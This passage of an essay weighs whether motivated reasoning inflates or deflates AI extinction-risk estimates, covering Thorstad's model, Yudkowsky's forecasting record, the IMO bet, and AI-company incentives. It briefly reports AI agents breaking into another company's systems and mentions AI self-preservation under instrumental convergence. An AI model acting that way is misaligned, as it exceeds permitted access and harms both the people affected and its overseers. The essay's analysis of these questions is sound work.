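People who think this century's risk is very high can avoid this result if they expect the danger to pass. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls permanently to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries of value. (Thorstad's text gives 160, but his table and formula give that figure only for a later risk of 0.01%.) If the 20% risk lasts fifty centuries instead, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century.

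Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so quickly or so far. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details of how this would cut the risk enough. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord attributes very little of the total risk to natural causes. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will itself end the dangerous period.

His result weakens the case that Ord had a motive to exaggerate, but doesn't rule one out. In this model, a high estimate doesn't help a forecaster show that reducing existential risk matters more than anything else if the forecaster expects the danger to stay constant. But Ord expects the danger to pass, and named his book after the perilous period. If two dangerous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries when the present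 risk is 20%, but only about 2 when it is 2%. A higher estimate therefore does help Ord's case on his own assumptions. It may also help persuade readers who have never seen the model, since people usually take a likely disaster more seriously than an unlikely one.

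## Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecasting record

Ord's forecasts can't be scored for a century, but Eliezer Yudkowsky has been forecasting technological disasters since the 1990s, so some of the dates he predicted have passed. By 2022 he was writing that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone on Earth. Many people who worried about AI trusted his judgement because he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had done more than anyone else to develop and spread the concern.

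Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people trusted Yudkowsky's estimates too much. He thought readers should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who had thought about AI risk for a long time. He listed past forecasts as evidence that Yudkowsky's record was mixed at best and that he tended to state dramatic views too confidently. Garfinkel still took the danger seriously, and put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middling single-digit percentage.

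Garfinkel, too, had a stake in the argument, which he disclosed. He believed that excessive fear was leading people to neglect other risks, was harming newcomers, and was making the field look like a cult. He also warned readers that he had cherry-picked his examples and that there was about a 50% chance he would later want to correct something.

### Two forecasts that failed

The oldest example is an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty. He guessed that nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought that someone was virtually certain to misuse it, and that humanity would probably die out unless a superhuman AI came first. In March 1999, on a mailing list about future technology, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of "making it", as quoted in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, 1999). His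 most realistic date for a nanotechnology war was before 2015. Neither the technology nor the war had arrived by the dates he gave.

Yudkowsky's solution was to build the AI quickly, and the Singularity Institute was created in July 2000 to do it. In 2001 he expected its small team to produce an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". In *Re: When Singularity?* (2002), he kept the same range but called 2008 to 2015 more likely. No such AI existed by 2020. The institute also sponsored a new programming language, Flare, which, according to its documentation, would solve problems that no other language realistically could. Garfinkel thought the technical work from those years had turned out to be of little use, though he admitted he hadn't properly read some of it.

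A bolder forecast isn't on Garfinkel's list. In *Re: life extension advocacy plans*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the mailing list that people under forty essentially had a "cast-iron guarantee" of not dying of old age. He expected new technologies to either kill everyone or save everyone before 2030, which is still a few years away, and he gave a later date no real probability.

### Two arguments without a verdict

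Garfinkel's next example is Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would transform the world. They argued on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains both exchanges. Yudkowsky imagined a small team having a few deep insights and writing an AI that can reprogram itself and rapidly becomes far more intelligent than people. He described this as "a brain in a box in a basement." Garfinkel dates this remark to 2008, but it comes from the 2011 debate, when Yudkowsky was in his early thirties.

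Yudkowsky gave several reasons for thinking that a short program might be enough to match a human mind: a human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, the brain doesn't look very complicated, and a small change in brain design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. Garfinkel replied that even if this were true, the main obstacle might still be the computing power needed to train the program. The AI systems of the following decade did need enormous amounts of computing power and data, and Hanson had stressed both.

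Hanson also made mistakes in the debate. He praised Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky more reasonable than Hanson on some other points. But Garfinkel made one of Yudkowsky's claims sound more extreme than it was. His main text has Yudkowsky suggesting that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. In the full quotation, which is in a footnote, Yudkowsky begins by saying that this "doesn't sound right", except at the very end of a process that would first take years. The central question, whether an AI will at some point improve itself abruptly, is still open.

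The other unresolved example concerns the case for AI risk. Yudkowsky has recalled that in the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%. Garfinkel thought the arguments available then were too weak to support that estimate, because they relied on a very sudden takeoff, which many researchers later doubted. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that the arguments work just as well if the takeoff lasts a year instead of a week.

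Garfinkel made a similar complaint about a 2016 talk in which Yudkowsky relied on "coherence arguments". These are arguments about how advanced AI will behave, based on a theorem that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it were maximising some quantity. The AI-safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the theorem implies little about what an AI would actually do. Garfinkel found the objection convincing but didn't know how many researchers agreed. Neither example is a failed forecast, so they count against Yudkowsky only for readers who accept Garfinkel's criticisms.

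### How much the misses prove

Several readers complained that Garfinkel had listed only bad examples. He replied that he had acknowledged this, and that it was fair because Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. But a list of misses can't give an error rate, since six misses could come from ten forecasts or from six hundred.

Cherry-picking matters less when the forecaster claimed to be nearly certain. If a critic finds two failures among claims made with 99% confidence, the forecaster either made about two hundred such claims or was overconfident. But Yudkowsky didn't claim to be nearly certain of the forecasts that clearly failed. He called the 2010 date for nanotechnology a guess and the dates for AI probable. His 70% chance of disaster had no deadline, and one miss at 70% would prove little. The 2001 "guarantee" would be a much better test, but its deadline hasn't passed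 yet.

Readers also objected that it was unfair to judge Yudkowsky by what he wrote at twenty. He has told people to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel answered that the nanotechnology forecast resembles the current one about AI, and that Yudkowsky had thought hard about the earlier forecast and helped start an organisation because of it. Garfinkel added that when Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he mostly explained why he had been slow to see the danger of AI, not why his dates had been wrong. The old forecast deserves some weight, but much less than one from last year would.

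Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected on different grounds, writing that Yudkowsky was one of the best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for breaking new ground. He argued that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided big claims. Ngo also suspected that Yudkowsky states what his own arguments imply, while others look better calibrated because they first adjust their numbers towards what their colleagues think. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but said this was no reason to adopt his probabilities.

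Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky was overconfident. He wanted readers to correct for this and then still take his view of the world seriously, and he gave an example to show that the exact probabilities matter little. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and everyone else gives them 10%. If a funder halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and gives it 30% of the weight, the result is

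0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 ≈ 0.2,

which is only twice what the funder would get by ignoring him. Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a decision about a grant. Shah replied that the factor can be far larger. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. Anyone who adopted that figure would have to think that preventing extinction by pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000. Ngo's correction removes most of that effect, but only for readers who make it, and Garfinkel was worried about newcomers who take the number as it stands.

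### Gold at the mathematics olympiad

The best-documented evidence in Yudkowsky's favour comes from his disagreement with Paul Christiano, who expected AI to transform the world more gradually. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave gold a chance of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. They bet reputation rather than money on the outcome.

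In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both reported gold-medal scores. Some people at first doubted that the results met the terms, but Christiano confirmed that they did. He had also given a chance of under 4% that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Neither company's model solved that problem, the sixth, so the result didn't count against him.

The likelihood ratio compares how strongly each man had expected what happened:

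0.16 / 0.08 = 2.

If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. Christiano described the stakes as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky (a doubling of the odds) against an eighth of a bit for himself. An observer who had trusted the two men equally and took that doubling at face value would now give Yudkowsky's judgement two-thirds of the weight.

But both men thought gold unlikely, and some others did better.

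| Forecaster, early 2022 | Chance of gold | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | −2.53 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | −1.83 |
| A commenter on Christiano's post | 30% | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| A play-money prediction market | 40% | 0.36 | −0.92 |

The market's figure is not very reliable, because a single trader had just pushed it down from 58%. But superforecasters in a tournament that year thought gold even less likely than Christiano did.

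Another commenter argued that doubling the odds was far too much, and that an observer should multiply them by about 1.05, which would move an even split only to about 51%. Christiano largely agreed. Each man had spent a few hours on a question outside his own work, and the answer didn't depend much on their deeper disagreements about intelligence. They had chosen it because they couldn't find a better question that would be settled in time. Yudkowsky complained that the events he named that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, were ones he thought could well happen anyway.

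A ratio near 1.05 seems more accurate than 2 for judging the two men. Even a ratio of 2 gives little support to Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom. A reader who gave his overall view a 5% chance of being right and then doubled the odds would raise that chance to about 9.5%.

Christiano did treat the result as important evidence about AI. More than three years before it, he wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

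### Towards alarm or towards speed

Overconfidence needs no motive, so a charge of motivated reasoning depends on whether Yudkowsky's errors favoured what he wanted.

In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Yudkowsky (1999) urged the mailing list to create a superhuman AI "as fast as possible". When den Otter warned that such a being might kill everyone, Yudkowsky answered that he would rather take his chances with it than with nanotechnology. He was therefore pessimistic about nanotechnology and fairly hopeful about AI, and both forecasts supported the project he was promoting.

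His dates for AI also moved in a convenient direction. In March 1999 his most realistic date was 2020, but by 2001, when the institute existed and needed supporters, it was around 2008 or 2010. His explanation was that a better understanding of AI design might allow a small private team to succeed. Someone engaged in the motivated reasoning Kunda described would sincerely offer such a technical explanation, but so would someone whose understanding had improved. Early dates were also common among the people he read and talked to. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept to that range in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010).

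Yudkowsky later decided that AI itself was the main danger, so he gave up the plan he had founded an institute to carry out. Someone who reasoned only towards what he wanted probably wouldn't have done that. Overconfidence in his own understanding of AI explains both periods more easily. He once gave a good argument against such confidence, which applies equally well to his own later near-certainty. When den Otter put the chance that AI would kill everyone at "99.something %", Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: NANO: Custom molecules (gulp!)*, asked who is more likely to be totally wrong on a controversial question with no immediate evidence, a person who is 70% sure or one who is 99% sure.

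Yudkowsky's known misses lean more towards expecting technology too soon than towards alarm. He feared nanotechnology and, at the time, welcomed AI, but neither came as early as he expected. However, Garfinkel was looking for dramatic forecasts that had failed, and such forecasts nearly always predict too much change too soon. A forecast that was too slow, like Yudkowsky's 16% for the olympiad, wouldn't have made the list. So even the lean towards speed may come partly from how Garfinkel chose the examples.

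### What a fair audit would need

A fair audit would select forecasts by a rule fixed before the auditor looks at outcomes, such as taking every dated prediction in a person's published writing between two years, or a random sample of them. The auditor would also publish the exact wording of each prediction. The sample should be large enough to distinguish poor calibration from bad luck. A calibrated forecaster who gives 90% each time would get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time, but fourteen or fewer out of twenty only about 1% of the time.

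The auditor must also decide what counts as a forecast. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set 2010 as the target for building a self-improving AI, but he said this was a deadline for finishing before nanotechnology arrived, not the most likely date. Armstrong and Sotala's classification of statements about AI treats plans as a separate type that predicts success only if someone carries out the plan. Scoring 2010 as an ordinary forecast would be unfair to Yudkowsky. An old list of Singularity predictions was also unfair to him because it recorded only the earliest year of his range.

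Small differences in wording can matter even when both sides are careful. In the olympiad discussion, Yudkowsky spoke of AI having the ability by the end of 2025, while Christiano's final forecast required an AI built before that summer's contest. In a comment reproduced in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he had first given under 4% for the end of 2025, then raised this to 8% after looking at actual problems and medal thresholds. An auditor who used the earlier figure would get a likelihood ratio of at least 4 instead of 2.

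Someone other than Yudkowsky should score his forecasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a well-known forecaster of AI, rated his own predictions 86% accurate in 2010. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), some independent estimates were much lower.

The closest thing to such an audit covers three science-fiction writers. Holden Karnofsky wanted to know how well thoughtful people had predicted technology, without studying only those famous for being right. As Karnofsky (2022) explained in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, he asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by the "Big Three" of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Of the predictions Arb could clearly mark right or wrong, Asimov and Clarke got a little under half right and Heinlein about a third. Many of the marks are open to dispute. Without stated probabilities, the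 percentages also can't show whether the writers were overconfident, and how impressive they are depends on how hard the predictions were.

In January 2025, a researcher automating parts of Arb's method asked in *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* whom to audit next. One reader wanted a database of exact wordings, or at least a large random sample. Readers suggested Yudkowsky and Christiano, among others, but nobody seems to have published an audit of this kind for either man.

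## Who gains from high and low estimates of AI risk

Garfinkel disclosed that he had a stake in how seriously people took Yudkowsky. Nearly everyone who argues about AI risk has some stake in the debate. People who study the danger need grants, companies that build AI need investors and customers, and governments want the wealth and military power that AI might bring. Critics disagree about whether these interests push estimates of the risk up or down. Some also accuse AI companies of frightening the public on purpose.

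### A critique from inside effective altruism

In 2021 Linchuan Zhang, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argued that effective altruists should expect a lot of motivated reasoning in their own movement. He thought it most likely where people have strong ideological reasons to favour an answer in advance, where they seldom learn whether they were right and lose little by being wrong, and where they belong to an insular group with few respected outsiders to contradict them. Effective altruism, he wrote, met all three conditions. He admitted leaving out features in its favour, such as its habit of open and vigorous debate.

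Estimates of AI risk clearly meet the condition about feedback, because nobody can score an estimated chance of extinction. They fit the condition about insularity less well. For example, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid outside superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report.

Zhang also gave an example of a selection effect. A friend who traded cryptocurrency had told him that most crypto start-ups made sense only if bitcoin rose more than fivefold. The people who work at such start-ups will therefore be unusually optimistic about bitcoin, even if each reached that view honestly. Similarly, an organisation that works on AI risk mostly attracts people who already think the risk is high.

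A critic can check two of Zhang's predictions. If motivated reasoning is common, outsiders who look for errors in an organisation's analyses should find that most of the errors favour the conclusion the organisation wanted, and more careful reanalysis should usually lower the estimated benefit of the organisation's work.

Zhang's evidence came mostly from charities. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, had assumed that 5% of its members would stop giving each year, which proved too optimistic. The careers group 80,000 Hours had claimed credit for people's career changes, but some of those people said on closer questioning that it had played a much smaller part. A critic of Animal Charity Evaluators had found errors that mostly made animal charities look better. In Zhang's only example about global catastrophes, an outside reviewer recalculated the benefits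 claimed by ALLFED, a group that plans how to feed people after a disaster, and got a noticeably lower figure. The reviewer said that the figure was still large and that ALLFED stood out mainly for publishing its calculation at all.

None of these cases involves the probability of a catastrophe. Zhang claimed only that the evidence was what one would expect if motivated reasoning were common, which is much weaker than showing that it is common. The optimizer's curse also predicts that careful reanalysis will lower the figures, since people tend to found and fund the projects with the highest first estimates. Readers also offered counterexamples. One, who worked at Open Philanthropy, reported that every investigation of a possible AI grant had found the project nearly as likely to do harm as good.

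Carlsmith's 5% is the only AI risk estimate that several people have reworked. The superforecasters and Thorstad got lower figures, Soares got a much higher one, and Carlsmith later doubled his own.

A year after publishing the essay, Zhang wrote that he had treated effective altruists as a single group when a small number of people make the important decisions, and that he had criticised things people did when the movement's bigger problem was inaction. He knew of no decision that the essay had improved, and thought it probably hadn't been worth the time it took to write or read. A reader disagreed, pointing out that eleven other posts and the announcement of a contest for criticism of the movement had cited it. Zhang didn't retract his claim that motivated reasoning was a problem.

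### Which arguments get written down

In 2023, the forecaster Nuño Sempere gave a related reason for his unease about very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He thought that selection affected which arguments people discovered and passed on. Suppose there are twenty good arguments for high risk and twenty equally good ones for low risk. If paid researchers find fifteen of the arguments for high risk and a few hobbyists find five of those for low risk, a reader who weighs every published argument fairly will still see three times as many arguments for high risk.

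Agreement within a group can make this worse. A commenter on Zhang's essay described how he might judge newcomers naive because they didn't share his view of what was important. He would then notice that everyone he didn't consider naive agreed with him.

titotal, the blogger who simulated the optimizer's curse, explained in 2024 why the supply of arguments is so uneven. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has an obvious duty to warn people, raise money and prepare answers to objections. Someone who finds the arguments unconvincing usually shrugs and goes back to work. titotal compared this to religion, where believers knock on doors with well-made pamphlets but atheists don't, because very few atheists care enough. He put funding for AI safety at about half a billion dollars, and knew of almost no organisation devoted to doubting the danger. He had written many sceptical articles himself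 without earning a cent from them.

The people who do write against AI risk therefore often have some other reason to bother, such as anger, political loyalty or the fun of mocking strange ideas. Their critiques tend to be hostile or careless, so a newcomer who compares the two sides will find the worried one better informed and more polite. titotal argues that this would happen whether or not the danger was real. In his example of the campaign against the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, the more motivated side was right, so a reader can't correct for the gap simply by siding with the doubters.

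He also expected the gap to narrow once AI regulation threatened profits, as it had when fossil fuel companies started paying people to deny climate change. By 2026 some of the loudest critics of AI warnings were rich and powerful. But they mostly discussed the motives of the people giving the warnings rather than the size of the risk.

### Reasons for forecasters to lean high

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gave the fullest list of reasons to expect inflated estimates, some of which concern who enters a field. People become AI researchers partly because they believe that AI can change the world, and anyone with that belief can reasonably fear that the change will be for the worse. Many forecasters have links to effective altruism, and people who already worry about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

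Identity may also influence estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that among people who work on AI safety, stating a high "p(doom)", or estimated chance of catastrophe, had become a way to show commitment to the cause. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the same complaint, and traces the term to an inside joke in online rationalist circles in the late 2000s. Its main objection is that no evidence could show such a number to be wrong. It adds that nobody is penalized for a bad estimate, whereas a bookmaker who misprices a race loses money. If that is right, people have little reason not to give whatever estimate their friends admire, including one that is too low if their friends admire scoffing at the risk.

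Narayanan and Kapoor's last reason is that the logarithmic score penalizes forecasters without limit for giving 0% to an event that then happens, but hardly at all for overstating a rare danger. They concluded that it is rational for an unsure forecaster to report the high end of their range.

This is less of a bias than it sounds. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the true risk is 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The middle value is 0.1%, but the logarithmic score rewards the average,

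(0.01% + 0.1% + 10%) / 3 ≈ 3.4%.

The average is also the correct answer. If the forecaster faced 3,000 such dangers, a thousand of each kind, about 101, or 3.4%, would occur. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in a footnote that the score elicits the average, and suggested that the middle value might be closer to what people mean by a true belief. They may be right, but a policymaker who wants to know how often disasters will happen needs the average.

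In another footnote they conceded that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They found those reasons less persuasive and left them out of scope, arguing that people who want to restrict freedom because of a high estimate should have to defend it. This rule is defensible for making policy, but as a way to detect bias it has the same flaw as Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's misses, since someone who looks only for reasons to overestimate will not find reasons to underestimate. They also did not apply the rule to their own conclusion that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter asked how they could know that if the risk was too uncertain to estimate.

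### Reasons to lean low

The first reason to doubt low estimates is financial. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the dangers of AI worse. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the two or three leading AI companies, so he was describing pressures on himself as well as on his rivals. Quartz reported that he had called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in an earlier essay.

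Jacob Coxon did research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. If he is right, they are engaging in strategic misrepresentation by giving the public lower estimates of risk than they believe.

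Investors and governments also have reasons to favor low estimates. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, puts the risk at 0%. Cosmos Institute calls that figure impossible to justify for something nobody has ever been able to test. President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A leader who wants to win a race has a reason to doubt forecasts that would justify slowing down. However, Trump didn't give a probability, so there is no estimate of his to judge as too low.

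Money can't fully explain low estimates. One of the lowest published estimates comes from Thorstad, an academic philosopher with no obvious financial interest in AI. And some of the people with the most to gain from AI give high estimates. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger, responding to Coxon's resignation, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

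### The charge that companies sell fear

High figures from inside the industry have led other critics to suspect a commercial motive for alarm. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, said on a podcast in May 2025 that Anthropic had a pattern of "making the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern". He accepted that losing control of AI was worth worrying about, but he saw no evidence for the level of alarm and suspected an agenda. In October he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Both quotations come from Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article that openly sides with Sacks.

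Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Suppose that safety rules cost every AI company $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $5 billion would lose 1% of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would lose all of it. The large company might welcome the rules despite their cost. It would gain whether or not the danger was real, so the gain is not evidence that the company exaggerated the danger.

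Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said at a conference in September 2026 that AI companies were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. He asked, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Huang had earlier accused Amodei of believing that only he could build AI safely and therefore wanting to control the industry. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie". Huang also has a large financial stake, because the companies he was criticising buy Nvidia's chips and would probably buy fewer if they slowed down.

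Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days after Huang's speech. He wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees, that leading companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments later coordinate the pace internationally. He noted that critics had already accused Anthropic of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

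The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected the responses to Amodei. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind backed him, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", and said the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the leading companies "a cartel by any other name", because Amodei wanted exemptions from competition law that would let them coordinate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also argued that burdensome rules would protect Anthropic from new rivals, though it acknowledged that Amodei might have some benevolent intentions.

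Others pointed to Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that the company had already filed a confidential draft of the paperwork. The critic Dave Karpf, who has written about technology executives' manifestos for years, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf (2026) was willing to grant in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern was genuine, but added in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei wasn't concerned enough to delay the share sale.

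### What the critics' charges can prove

Amodei was publishing research on AI risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed, as he pointed out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). This weakens the charge that he invented the danger as advertising, but not the charge that he now overstates it, because a new incentive can strengthen a belief he already held.

Some readers think Amodei understates the risk. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Amodei's January 2026 essay and read its message as saying that AI might kill everyone, but that one should be careful not to take this too seriously or say it too plainly. He objected that Amodei dismissed more worried people as "quasi-religious". Within a year, critics had accused Amodei of both exaggerating the danger and playing it down. A chief executive who wants customers, investors and lenient regulators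 has reasons to do both, so knowing his financial interests does little to predict whether his estimate will be high or low.

Sacks's challenge to stop building is harder to dismiss, because he compares what the companies say with what they do. The companies usually answer that a single company can't stop the race. Suppose a company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it keeps building and 19% if it alone stops, because its rivals would carry on. It could sincerely believe in a 20% risk and still continue. Building AI is therefore weak evidence that a company doesn't believe its own warnings.

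But the 19% is also an estimate, and a company that put the risk at 5% if it stopped would find it much harder to justify continuing. Amodei argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. Coxon thought that his colleagues' "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped them justify pressing on. If AI companies engage in motivated reasoning, it is more likely to affect their estimates of what would happen without them than their estimates of the danger. They publish few numbers of the first kind, so outsiders have little to check.

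Amodei has also objected to assigning a single probability to disaster. In the sequel to his essay, he wrote that building AI isn't like rolling dice with fixed odds, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. This is sensible, but it makes a warning harder to test. If no disaster happens, he can credit the precautions, and his critics can say there was never much danger.

### Statements that cost the speaker something

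Courts have long treated a statement as more believable when it harms the person who makes it. Coxon's resignation is the clearest recent example in the dispute over AI. Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. Most other researchers who had resigned over safety did so after years in the job, when they presumably already owned their shares.

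Coxon also wrote that the people building AI really think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Someone who expected the fear to raise the company's value would have done better to wait two months. His sacrifice is good evidence that he means what he says, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His announcement also drew more than 115 million views, and some people value attention more than money. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, so he was warning about what competition might lead to.

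A resignation, like a bet, is better evidence of sincerity than of accuracy. Coxon gave up money by resigning, but that doesn't strengthen his reasons for thinking the risk is high. Reporters also have little reason to cover a researcher who quits because he finds the danger overblown and the work dull, so the public mostly hears about resignations by people who think the risk is high. If the most frightened employees leave a company, the average risk estimate among those who remain will fall, even though nobody has changed their mind.

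Hubinger kept his job, but part of his statement is still awkward for his employer. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A company might like people to think its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, but it is harder to see how it gains from a senior researcher announcing that it has no such plan. The statement might benefit Anthropic if it helped bring in rules that slowed its rivals. Amodei did call for such rules three days later, though his proposals would bind Anthropic as well.

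Companies can also make decisions that put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI paused some of its training for about two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents behaved in ways it didn't intend, including breaking into another company's systems. The pause set OpenAI back against its competitors, which advertising alone wouldn't require. But the company would have had reason to stop and fix this behavior even if it thought extinction very unlikely.

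### Whether estimates differ by employer

Individual cases can't show how common motivated estimates are, but a survey that compared people with different interests might. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and reported the answers of safety researchers, academics and industry staff separately. He asked them to rate their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and did not ask for probabilities. "AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

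| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

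Safety researchers were far more worried than the rest, as Zhang would expect, and as Narayanan and Kapoor would too. Academics and industry staff differed much less. Industry staff were the most likely to call the risks overstated, but they were a little less confident than academics that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, and they were the least likely of the three groups to call safety work a waste of time. If salaries drove people to play down the risk, industry staff should have given the most dismissive answers to every question.

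Only seven safety researchers seem to have answered these questions, since every average for them is a whole number of sevenths, and the industry averages fit a group of fourteen. The two-point gap between these groups on whether the risks are overstated is too large to be explained by chance, but the 0.3-point gap between academics and industry staff could easily be chance. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and he acknowledged that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey, so their answers may reflect views common in that programme.

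Larger surveys suggest that concern about AI risk extends beyond people whose jobs depend on it. Field cites one by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. The respondents were published AI researchers, many of whom could lose funding or freedom in their work if governments restricted AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor discount that survey because the people who chose to answer may have been unusually worried, a weakness Field also admits in his own survey.

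Even a large, representative survey that found the same gap would not show what causes it. Safety researchers may give alarming answers because their jobs depend on the danger, or they may have taken those jobs because they were already alarmed. They may also know something the others don't. Field prefers this last explanation. People more familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also be reversed, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

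A sceptic could use Field's data to argue the reverse. The safety researchers knew less than the others about some standard machine-learning methods, so perhaps they worry because they don't understand the engineering. Expertise in one subject doesn't show which group's fears are better founded.

In a small experiment within his survey, Field also randomly assigned people to read one of four short passages, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI, then asked for their views again. Random assignment kept worried people from choosing the warnings themselves. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that doubters simply haven't heard the arguments, because a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of study.

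A better test would follow the same people as they changed jobs. If their estimates were already high before they joined a safety organisation, the job can't have caused them. If their estimates rose after they joined, either the salary or what they learned there could be responsible. People who left would help to separate the two, because they lose the salary but keep the knowledge. Field surveyed each person in a single sitting, so he couldn't make that comparison.

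## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

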